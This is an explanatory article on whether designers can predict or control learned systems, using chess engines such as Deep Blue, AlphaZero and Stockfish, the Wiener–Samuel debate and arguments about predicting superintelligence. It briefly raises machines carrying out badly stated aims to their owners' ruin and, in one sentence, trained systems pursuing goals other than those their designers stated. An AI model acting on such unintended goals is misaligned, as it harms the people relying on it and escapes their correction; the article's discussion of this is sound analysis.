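# Whether designers can predict or control the specific behaviour of a learned system such as a chess engine

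## How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Programmers have worked on such programs since the late 1940s, and the best engines now play far better than any person. Chess federations measure strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the game points. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, reached 2882 in 2014. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts today's engines far above 3000.

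The people who build chess engines know what the engine is for and expect it to win, but they usually cannot say which move it will play next, and many of them could not find that move themselves during a game. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* describes his work on the chip inside Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. Hsu qualified the title by saying that he had known "close to nothing" about the game.

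A *designer* here is anyone who writes a system's program, sets its objective or trains it. The *objective* is the result the designer builds or trains the system to achieve, such as winning the game. A *specific behaviour* is the action the system takes in a particular situation, which in chess is one move in one position. Whether designers can predict or control specific behaviour matters most for learned systems, where training rather than a programmer determines much of what the system does. Chess is useful for studying this because its rules are complete, nobody disputes who won, and engines exist both with and without learning.

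### The tree and the evaluation function

From the current position, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. This branching structure is called the *game tree*. A player typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, so one move by each side already gives a thousand or more continuations. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10<sup>47</sup>.

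In principle, each of those positions is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, and a program that could work through the whole tree could determine which. Programmers have done this for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and Regan reports that the resulting tables fill 140 terabytes in their web-accessible form. With a full board the calculation is infeasible, so the engine has to stop before the end of the game and estimate the result.

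The estimate comes from an *evaluation function*, which scores how good a position is. Shannon proposed the idea in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and engines still use it. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The function then adjusts the total for factors such as an exposed king, an isolated pawn or pieces with few squares to move to.

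*Search* is the other half: working through possible moves and replies to see where they lead. Shannon's rule for combining the two goes by the name of *minimax*, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose White is to move and has three legal moves, and Black has three replies to each. (A real position has about ten times as many of both.) The engine generates the nine positions that can arise and evaluates each from White's side, in centipawns:

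| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | −780 | +110 | +90 | −780 |
| Knight to the centre | +40 | +25 | +60 | +25 |
| Rook to the open file | +15 | +70 | +30 | +15 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest number in its row. Taking the pawn looks good in two of the three lines, but in the third Black captures the queen. The engine plays the move whose lowest number is highest, which is the knight move at +25.

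The programmers wrote the rules of chess, some values for pieces and positions, and an instruction to choose the move with the highest minimum score, but none of them specified the move the engine chose. Suppose one of them raises the value of a rook on an open file by 15 points. The scores in the bottom row become +30, +85 and +45, the lowest is now +30, and the engine plays the rook move instead. The programmer was thinking about rooks in general and may never have seen this position. Searching one move deeper could change the choice again.

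An engine does not need every number in the table. The knight move guarantees White at least +25. Black's first reply to the rook move gives +15, so the rook move can't be worth more than that to White, and the engine rejects it without evaluating the other two replies. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the answer. It saves the most work when the engine tries good moves first. If the engine had started with the knight move, it could also have rejected the queen capture after one reply, and would have needed only five evaluations instead of all nine. In the best case, pruning cuts the number of evaluations to roughly its square root, which lets an engine search about twice as deep in the same time.

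Working engines add two refinements that do affect the move. The evaluation function is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine plays out the pending captures before evaluating. Most engines also use rules of thumb, which are usually right, to search unpromising moves less deeply than promising ones. Regan credits such rules with much of the progress in chess software, but using them loses the guarantee that pruning preserves, because a good move that looks poor at first can get too little search.

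### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It worked on the principles just described, at enormous speed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, set out how they built it. An IBM computer with 30 processors controlled 480 special-purpose chips, each of which could generate moves, search and evaluate 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Software searched the upper part of the tree and handed positions down to the chips, which searched the last few levels. Over the longer searches of the match the machine averaged 126 million positions per second, with a sustained peak of 330 million. (Hsu's slides give about 200 million, which is closer to what the machine managed in quiet positions.)

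In three minutes, Deep Blue could search every line about twelve single moves deep, six by each side. It followed forcing lines, which are full of checks and captures, much further, and its builders estimated that some reached 40 single moves.

The human labour went into the evaluation function, which added up the values of about 8,000 patterns. The team had created and tuned the large majority of them by hand. One table covered only rooks on files, the columns of the board. For each file, the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood there, what blocked the way, whether the rook's own side had a pawn on it, how many rooks were available and how central the file was. It then looked up a value for that combination. Another rule gave a rook about half the credit for an open file when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn and so clear the way. Campbell and colleagues call this feature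 critically important in the second game of the match.

An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the team spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The team added many of the new features to fix specific faults that had shown up in the 1996 games and in practice against a grandmaster. The designers therefore shaped the machine's play indirectly and mostly after the fact. When they saw a bad move, they asked what general consideration the evaluation function left out, and gave that consideration a number. Those numbers could also be wrong. An automated tool showed that the values for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, and the team raised them.

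People did write down moves in one part of the system, the opening book. Four grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, compiled about 4,000 positions with a stored move for each, and a small "override" book allowed last-minute changes. The team prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected from Kasparov, but none of that preparation came up in the match. For positions outside the book, the system used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give bonuses of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had favoured. These bonuses influenced the search but did not dictate the move. For endgames, the search used stored tables to look up whether any position with five or fewer pieces was lost.

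### AlphaZero

Twenty years later the company DeepMind built AlphaZero, an engine with almost none of this handwork. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the engine, which replaces the evaluation function with a neural network. A neural network is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called *weights*, are set by training rather than by hand.

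AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a single value *v*, between −1 and +1, that estimates how the game will end. The move probabilities are an example of a *policy*, a written or learned rule that maps a situation to an action. In a finished engine, the full policy is the network and the search together, because both are needed to produce the move.

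Training started from random weights, and so from random play. The program then played against itself, and in each position it ran a search (described below) that produced its own set of proportions over the moves, **π**. It picked a move according to those proportions, with some random noise thrown in so that it would try unfamiliar moves. When the game was over, the rules of chess gave the score *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusted the weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

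$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term falls when the network's estimate *v* gets closer to the actual result. The second falls when the network's move probabilities get closer to those produced by the search, so the network learns to imitate the output of its own search. The third penalises large weights, and the constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular piece or move. The adjusted network played the next games, and the loop continued for 44 million games over about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games.

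The search also differs from Deep Blue's. It is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds the tree in many short passes, 800 per move in training. Each pass starts at the current position and goes down the tree, favouring moves that earlier passes have visited less, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good values. When a pass reaches an unexplored position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the running average for every move along the path. After the last pass, the engine in match play makes the move with the most visits.

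Averaging replaces minimax here because a neural network occasionally makes large errors. Minimax tends to carry the largest error up to the root of the tree, whereas Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel out in an average.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while searching about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million. They also traced AlphaZero's search in one position from those games as it grew from a hundred passes to a million. The search explored one pawn move, c6, but AlphaZero eventually played a different one, d5. The move still depended on the search, even though the trained network was fixed.

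The team that built AlphaZero said it started with "no domain knowledge except the game rules", which is nearly right. The designers also chose a grid-shaped encoding that suits a chessboard, scaled the random noise to the usual number of legal moves, and called a draw when a training game ran too long. They gave it no piece values or opening theory, yet it came to play the common human openings during training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) observed in *AlphaZero* that it also seemed to value material less than players usually do, and that it gave up pieces early for advantages that arrived much later. Whatever prompted those sacrifices was somewhere in the weights, but that does not mean anyone can read it there.

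### Stockfish changes over

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop in public, switched from a hand-written evaluation to a learned one. The old evaluation was a weighted sum of features of a position, such as material, mobility and king safety. Experts defined the features and set their weights through a mixture of manual and automatic tuning.

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second evaluation, a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and keep the rest, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by moderate-depth searches. They kept the alpha-beta search. In one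 test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The encyclopedia page *Stockfish NNUE* records that the version with the network searched at roughly half the speed.

At first users had to switch the network on. It reached the general public with Stockfish 12 on 2 September 2020, and the developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1. The current version is Stockfish 19, whose release entry in the source code is dated 5 September 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). According to the Stockfish team, its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another network, from the engine Leela Chess Zero, so people wrote neither the weights nor the scores used to train them.

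### What designers write, and what it means to predict or control

Set side by side, the three engines divide the work between people and training like this:

| Part of the engine | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | by hand | by hand | by hand |
| Objective | by hand | by hand | by hand |
| Search method | by hand | by hand | by hand |
| Stored openings | about 4,000 positions, by hand | none | left to the user |
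| Training procedure | minor tuning tools | by hand | by hand |
| Evaluation | about 8,000 features, mostly by hand | weights, from training | weights, from training |
| Move in an ordinary position | nobody wrote it | nobody wrote it | nobody wrote it |

The bottom row is the same in every column. Deep Blue already had a gap between what its designers wrote and what it played. Learning widened that gap because the numbers in the calculation are no longer chosen by someone who could say what each one is for.

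To *predict* a move is to name it before the engine plays it. A person can do this by understanding the position and the program, or by running the engine, or a copy of it, on the same position and seeing what it plays. The second method, *prediction by running*, requires no insight into why the engine chooses the move, and it can fail. Deep Blue's parallel search was non-deterministic because small differences in timing affected which processor did which job, so two runs on the same position could produce different moves. A designer who cannot predict the move may still correctly predict who will win, or how often the engine will blunder in a thousand games.

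To *control* a system's behaviour is to fix something about it in advance, and designers can fix more or less. They control the action when they fix exactly what the system does. Deep Blue's opening book fixed the move in 4,000 of the 10<sup>47</sup> possible chess positions.

Designers can control the range of actions a system may take while leaving the choice among them open. AlphaZero's network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others. The designers can therefore be sure that the engine will never move a bishop like a knight, whatever weights training produces, even if they cannot predict any of the moves it will make.

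Designers can choose the result that a system pursues by setting its aim. AlphaZero's designers did this with the scores of +1, 0 and −1, and changing those scores would change what the training works towards. Deep Blue's team could adjust the aim more finely, using a table that made draws more or less attractive depending on the opponent and the state of the match. That team wrote the aim directly into the program that chose the moves, whereas AlphaZero's designers wrote it into the training, so the resulting engine pursues it only as far as the training succeeded.

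## Setting an objective without choosing the moves

People often say that a computer does only what someone tells it to do. Taken literally, this would mean that an engine's move could never surprise its programmers, because one of them must have told the engine to play it. The saying is older than electronic computers, and people have argued about its meaning for almost as long as such computers have existed.

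### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The usual source is Ada Lovelace's 1840s memoir on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, responded to Lovelace's remark in 1950 and thought it reasonable given the evidence she had. He also noticed that it does not contain the word "only", which later versions add. Her remark requires us to know how to order a machine to search through moves and compare the results, but not to know which move will come out best.

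Turing then took up a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and explained that this was mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He might wrongly assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, then forget he had assumed it. These surprises came from his own mistakes, and he expected critics to reply that they reflect no credit on the machine.

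Turing's other answer is better: people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. The rules of chess take only a few pages to write down, and they determine whether the opening position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but nobody knows which. Similarly, a programmer can know every line of an engine's code without knowing what move it will play.

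Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the machine's rules of operation stay fixed, and that learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. In AlphaZero, likewise, the formula that adjusts the weights stays the same throughout training while the weights keep changing.

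Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a chess machine might beat the person who designed its program. It added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily make the machine play worse.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon wrote a program that learned to beat him, though at checkers rather than chess. He worked essentially alone. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he used both rote learning, in which a program stores what it has already worked out, and a more general kind, in which the program changes its own evaluation function.

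In a simplified example of this second method, the evaluation function counts how many pieces the program is ahead, with a weight of 10, and how many more moves it has available than its opponent, with a weight of 1. One move will win a piece a few turns later but leave the program with four fewer available moves than its opponent, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. Another wins nothing but leaves the program with three more available moves, so it scores 3. The program chooses the first move. After comparing its wins with its losses over several dozen games, it raises the weight on available moves to 2. In the same position, the first move now scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the second scores 6, so the program chooses the second. The programmer decided what to count and wrote the rule for changing the weights, but did not choose the new weight or the new move.

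Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that programs like this refuted the old saying. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) reported that checkers machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He wrote that they therefore "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He granted that the machines could weigh only a fixed list of factors, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and in the weights the machines had settled on.

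Wiener acknowledged the limits of these game-playing programs. The checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame because most of them followed one strategy from start to finish, and the chess programs of the time played like fair amateurs. He also conceded that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But he argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, and that by then it is too late to prevent any damage.

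Wiener also worried about badly stated aims. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, who might not discover for six months that nobody was buying them. A machine that had learned to fight by playing war games might win on points but sacrifice the country, if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Because people may be unable to step in once a fast machine has started, Wiener wanted them to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

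Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had set out to reject this assumption, stated in almost the same words. Samuel added that any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

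Samuel, whose program could beat him at checkers, denied that it had done anything he had not told it to do. He did not change his mind later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later view of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears largely unjustified.

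### The table of moves

Deep Blue gave Wiener's side a more striking example, because it beat the world champion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, used it to argue that machines must be able to do more than exactly what they are told. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a machine can do only exactly what its programmers tell it, move by move, then Deep Blue's programmers must have entered a move for every position it could meet.
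2. There are far too many positions for anyone to do this.
3. If the programmers had somehow done it, by entering the move they thought best in each position, the machine would have played no better than they did.
4. They were not world champions, so such a machine could not have beaten Kasparov.
5. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov.

The programmers therefore did not specify Deep Blue's moves one by one. The size of the table would show this even without the point about playing strength.

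Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the number of positions unmanageably large but don't give a figure. *Learning to Play* estimates it at 10<sup>47</sup>. Eight billion people, each entering a move for one position per second, would need about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> years to cover them all. Even if the estimate were a trillion times too high, the number would still be unmanageable.

The table's own entries rule out most positions, but it must still cover every choice the opponent could make. If the stored first move is a push of the king's pawn, the table needs no entries for games that open with the queen's pawn. But with 30 possible replies each time, ten moves by the opponent give 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, sequences. Many of these lead to the same positions, but after ten moves the game has barely left the opening.

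The premise about strength is less secure, because people find better moves when they have days to think than when they have three minutes. Campbell and colleagues recall that Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, lost a match to Mike Valvo at correspondence chess, which gives players a long time for each move. They could see that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than the machine. Programmers who filled in a table at leisure, with advice from grandmasters, would therefore produce something that plays better than they do under time limits, though it would still contain every mistake they could not see however long they looked.

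The table in the argument is limited because people choose its entries, not because it is a table. Stored endgame tables are never wrong about whether a position is won or lost, which no human player can match. A program calculated their entries without using anyone's opinion about good moves.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast Deep Blue with a toaster. A toaster's designer pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. If someone puts in cloth instead, the cloth may catch fire. Deep Blue's programmers could not picture each situation in this way, but they had good reason to think its moves would tend to lead to won positions, without knowing what those moves would be.

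Bostrom and Yudkowsky also say that the programmers "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to predict the machine's play. The table argument shows only that the programmers did not choose the moves, and people can often predict things they did not choose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the further claim that predicting a stronger player means playing as well as that player.

### Two senses of "told"

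Much of the disagreement comes from the word "told", which can mean two things. A program *entails* a move if the code, the weights, the position, and any random numbers or variations in processor timing together determine the move. A person *selects* a move if they consider the position and pick that move for it.

A pocket calculator gives answers that its programmer never chose. The programmer probably never thought about 7,919 × 6,841, but the program still determines that the answer is 54,173,879. This hardly matters with a calculator, because the programmer knows what a correct answer is and can check one by hand in a minute or two. Checking a chess engine's move by hand would mean working through millions of positions, and the programmer may not recognise the best move even after seeing it.

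Samuel was right that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions. His phrase about subsidiary intentions describes the checkers program's weights and moves well, because they followed from rules he had written and the machine could not depart from those rules. But his claim that nothing comes out unless it has been put in is true of a learning program only if what was put in includes the games it played, which no programmer wrote. The same rules with different games could have produced different weights and moves.

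Wiener was right that programmers do not choose what such a machine does. His remarks about unforeseen tactics, and about understanding that comes too late, describe what the programmer knew and chose. They can be true even if the machine only follows its program. Wiener also conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they build, which is consistent with Samuel's view.

They still disagreed about how much there was to fear, and here Samuel's argument is weaker. He reasoned that because the machine follows the programmer's rules, its intentions are the programmer's intentions. But an instruction can entail results that the person who gave it would have forbidden. Wiener's bottle factory does what its owner told it to do, and ruins him. The warning even depends on something Samuel insisted on, that machines carry out the purpose people put into them. (Training can also produce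 a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers stated, which is a separate problem.)

Samuel came close to accepting this himself. Wiener wrote in 1952 that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted the line in 1981 and said the conclusion was still valid. A factory that buries its owner in bottles because he stated his aim carelessly would be a fair example of such a danger.

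Because the program determined each move without anyone having chosen it, Deep Blue's team could correct bad moves by changing the program, but mostly only after seeing them.

### Game 6 and the opening book

Designers do sometimes select a move, and Deep Blue's best-known sacrifice may be an example. The 1997 match was level before the sixth and last game. Kasparov, playing Black, chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely played, according to Seirawan in *1997 Rematch*. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn to h6, where it attacked a white knight. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight for a pawn on e6 instead of retreating it. The game lasted little more than an hour.

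The encyclopedia entry *Deep Blue Kasparov, 1997, Game 6* states that the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's hand-made opening book. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov knew that h6 could provoke a strong sacrifice but assumed that the machine's book did not cover it.

These accounts are second-hand, and what Campbell and colleagues wrote about the book is compatible with the story but does not confirm it. The preparation aimed at Kasparov never came up in the match, but the sacrifice could plausibly have been in the general part of the book, since it was a well-known line in an opening Kasparov seldom used. The move could also have come from the "extended book", Deep Blue's database of earlier grandmaster games, because players had tried it before.

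If the story is right, the team told Deep Blue to make this capture in both senses, since the program entailed the move and a person had selected it for that position. Anyone who had read the book could have named the move before the game began. But the sacrifice would work only if the engine could play the resulting positions well. The encyclopedia entry says that the programs Kasparov knew could not, and that several had explicit instructions not to play the capture because they lost too easily after it. People chose the capture for Deep Blue and ruled it out for weaker engines based on a general judgement of how well each engine would play afterwards, when it would have to find its own moves.

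The team used a formula to build the extended book instead of selecting the moves themselves. The book covered several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves of grandmaster games, and the formula gave each move played in those positions a bonus or a penalty. The score depended on how often and how recently grandmasters had played the move, how strong those players were, how their games had ended, and whether commentators had praised or criticised the move. If the move d4 received a bonus of 10 points, a tenth of a pawn, Deep Blue ran its usual search and preferred d4 unless another move came out more than 10 points better. When one move's bonus was far larger than the others, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

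In one game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue with no hand-made opening book. The extended book still kept it on established lines until the thirteenth move, when Kasparov played something new. Kasparov won that game, but Deep Blue had reached a respectable position without using any of the moves its team had stored.

The second game of the 1997 match shows how the different methods took over from one another. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move.

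| Deep Blue's moves | How the machine arrived at them | Who selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Hand-made opening book | The team's grandmasters |
| 10 to 17 | Extended book, without a search | Nobody on the team; a formula picked them from earlier grandmaster play |
| 18 and 19 | Search, with bonuses of 17 and 9 points from the extended book | Nobody |
| 20 to 45 | Search and evaluation alone | Nobody |

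The team still influenced the last 26 moves through its evaluation function, including the rule about rooks behind pawns that could soon open a file. But the team had written that rule for rooks in general, before anyone knew these positions would arise.

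## Whether a designer can predict the next move

Someone who has played a friend for years may know exactly how the friend will answer a push of the king's pawn. The usual argument that designers cannot predict a strong engine's moves this way starts by assuming that they can.

### Vinge's principle

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Suppose someone could name the move an engine will play in every position.
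2. In a game of their own, that person could always play the move the engine would have played.
3. They would then play as well as the engine.
4. The engine's designers do not play as well as the engine.
5. So the designers cannot name its move in every position.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, uses the example of Deep Blue to argue for a general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

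Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his explanation of why he never wrote a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge thought writers face this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. An author has to make up what a character does, so the character cannot have an idea that the author can't think of.

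Fiction writers have some advantages over chess players who try to predict an engine's next move. They can spend a month on a plan that a character thinks of in a minute, and they can decide that the plan works. A chess player has to name the move the engine actually plays.

Arbital limits the principle to activities too complicated for perfect play and to predictions made without a machine's help. A reader commenting on the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its whole calculation on paper. That is true in principle, but at the speed of its longer searches in the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. A person working through one position per minute, without sleeping, would need about 43,000 years to predict one move. The principle therefore concerns what a person can predict in a reasonable time.

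*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, says that people playing Stockfish 17 could not predict its moves, because they would have to be at least as good at chess. This shows only that they could not predict every move. Someone who plays worse than the engine must mispredict its moves often enough, or badly enough, to account for the difference in strength, but one wrong prediction per game could be enough.

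### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents similar reasoning as a proof. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

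The proof rules out predicting all of the system's decisions, but a person might still predict nearly all of them. Someone who gets a few wrong is not making the same decisions as the system, so the proof's contradiction does not arise. Yampolskiy mostly allows for this, claiming only that people cannot predict "precisely and consistently" and granting that they may do better than chance. But he goes too far when he writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win. Its first nine moves in the second game of the 1997 match were ones they had stored in its opening book.

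In chess, a person who can predict each of a machine's moves before their own clock runs out can also play those moves. The inference that this person is as smart as the machine is weaker. A spy who reads a general's orders every morning could give the same orders to his own army and still know nothing about strategy. Yampolskiy could reply that if "smart" describes only the quality of someone's decisions, the spy is as smart as the general for as long as he can read the orders. But then "smarter than any person" has to mean smarter than any person without that kind of access, and the proof doesn't apply to people who have it. The reader who commented on Arbital's entry made the related point that if intelligence includes speed, a person who reproduces a machine's decisions very slowly is not as intelligent as the machine.

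The definition of superintelligence also leaves a gap in the proof, because a system can be smarter than any person overall without being better at every task. In noughts and crosses, for example, no system can beat a person who knows how to play. The proof therefore needs to be restricted to kinds of decision in which the system outperforms everyone, and to people without special access or machine help. With those restrictions, it is sound and essentially the same argument as Vinge's principle.

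Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if nobody can rule out a harmful action without predicting the exact action. AlphaZero's designers knew it would never play an illegal move, even though they could not predict which legal move it would choose.

### What a weaker player can still predict

Some moves are easy to predict. If a king is in check and the player has only one legal reply, anyone who knows the rules can name it. If one side has just captured a queen, the other side will usually recapture.

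Ordinary players often choose the same move as a strong engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared engines' choices with the moves people played on Lichess, a chess website. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish, searching 15 single moves deep, chose the same move as players rated around 1900 in 41% of positions, and matched players rated around 1100 about five percentage points less often.

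Although these players were not trying to predict Stockfish, their moves matched its choice more than a third of the time. A random guess among 30 legal moves would match about 3% of the time.

Naming a whole game is much harder than naming most of its moves. Suppose someone sees each position as it arises and has the same chance of naming the engine's move every time, independently of the other moves. The chance of naming all 40 of the engine's moves in a game is the chance of naming one, multiplied by itself 40 times:

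| Chance of naming each move | Average number missed in 40 | Chance of naming all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 70% | 12 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Real mistakes tend to cluster rather than occur independently. Someone may predict every move of a simple exchange of pieces and then miss several in a row when the position gets complicated. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes it more likely that a person will predict every move of a game. In an extreme case, a person could predict every move in nine games out of ten and none in the tenth, and would still be right 90% of the time.

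The percentage is also a poor measure of how well the predictor would play. Over 40 moves, someone who is right 90% of the time and plays the moves they predict will match the engine 36 times and differ four times. Those four moves may be just as good as the engine's, but if one of them loses a rook, a strong opponent will probably win.

A person who cannot name the engine's next move can still give probabilities. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, the engine chooses the moves they rate at 5% about 5% of the time. According to Arbital, anyone can achieve this when Deep Blue has 20 legal moves by giving each move 5%, but that forecast contains no information about chess. A better player might put 70% on a recapture, 20% on a check and 10% on everything else. This forecast could be equally well calibrated and much more informative about the engine's move.

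### Where perfect play is known

The argument for Vinge's principle fails where people already play perfectly, because no engine can play better than they do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

Someone who knows perfect play cannot always predict a perfect program's next move. The first player in noughts and crosses can start in any of the nine squares and still draw, so a perfect program might choose any of them. Later, when the opponent threatens to complete a line and the program cannot win at once, its move is easy to predict because its only good option is to block.

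Chess has the same mixture once few enough pieces remain. Programmers build the stored endgame tables, called *tablebases*, by working backwards:

1. The program lists every position in which a player has been checkmated, and marks each as lost for that player.
2. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, it marks the position as won.
3. If a player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent, it marks the position as lost.
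4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Every position without a mark is a draw.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program completes the smaller tables first.

Suppose an engine consults such a table in a position with twelve legal moves, and only one of them wins. Anyone with the same table, even a weak player, can predict the engine's move. If four of the moves win, the engine might play any of them unless its designers have added a rule, such as choosing the quickest checkmate.

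A weak system can also be hard to predict. Yudkowsky notes that a system could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches possibilities that they have trouble exploring. A system that behaves almost at random is also hard to predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, from different stages of its training. The weakest version they list matched at most 26% of human moves at any skill level, while the strongest matched up to 46%. The weakest version still played almost at random, as the engine does when training starts, so a person would have had more trouble guessing its moves than those of the strongest version.

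### A network that imitates Stockfish

The closest thing to an experimental test of Vinge's principle comes from a study of a different question. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could play strong chess without searching. They trained one to imitate Stockfish 16's evaluations, then measured how often it picked Stockfish's move and how well it played.

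The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. For each position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second per legal move estimating the player's chance of winning after that move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers trained the network to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To choose a move, the program ran the network on every legal move and played the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

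The researchers tested networks of three sizes on about 60,000 positions from games played in a different month. Roughly 15% of those positions, mostly from early in the game, had also appeared in the training data, which probably flatters the agreement figures slightly. They also gave the networks 10,000 chess puzzles and ran a tournament:

| Player | Picks Stockfish's best move | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
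|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million weights | 64.2% | 85.5% | 2007 |
| Network with 136 million weights | 68.5% | 92.1% | 2224 |
| Network with 270 million weights | 69.4% | 93.5% | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, with the same time per move as in the training data | 100%, by definition | 99.1% | 2706 |

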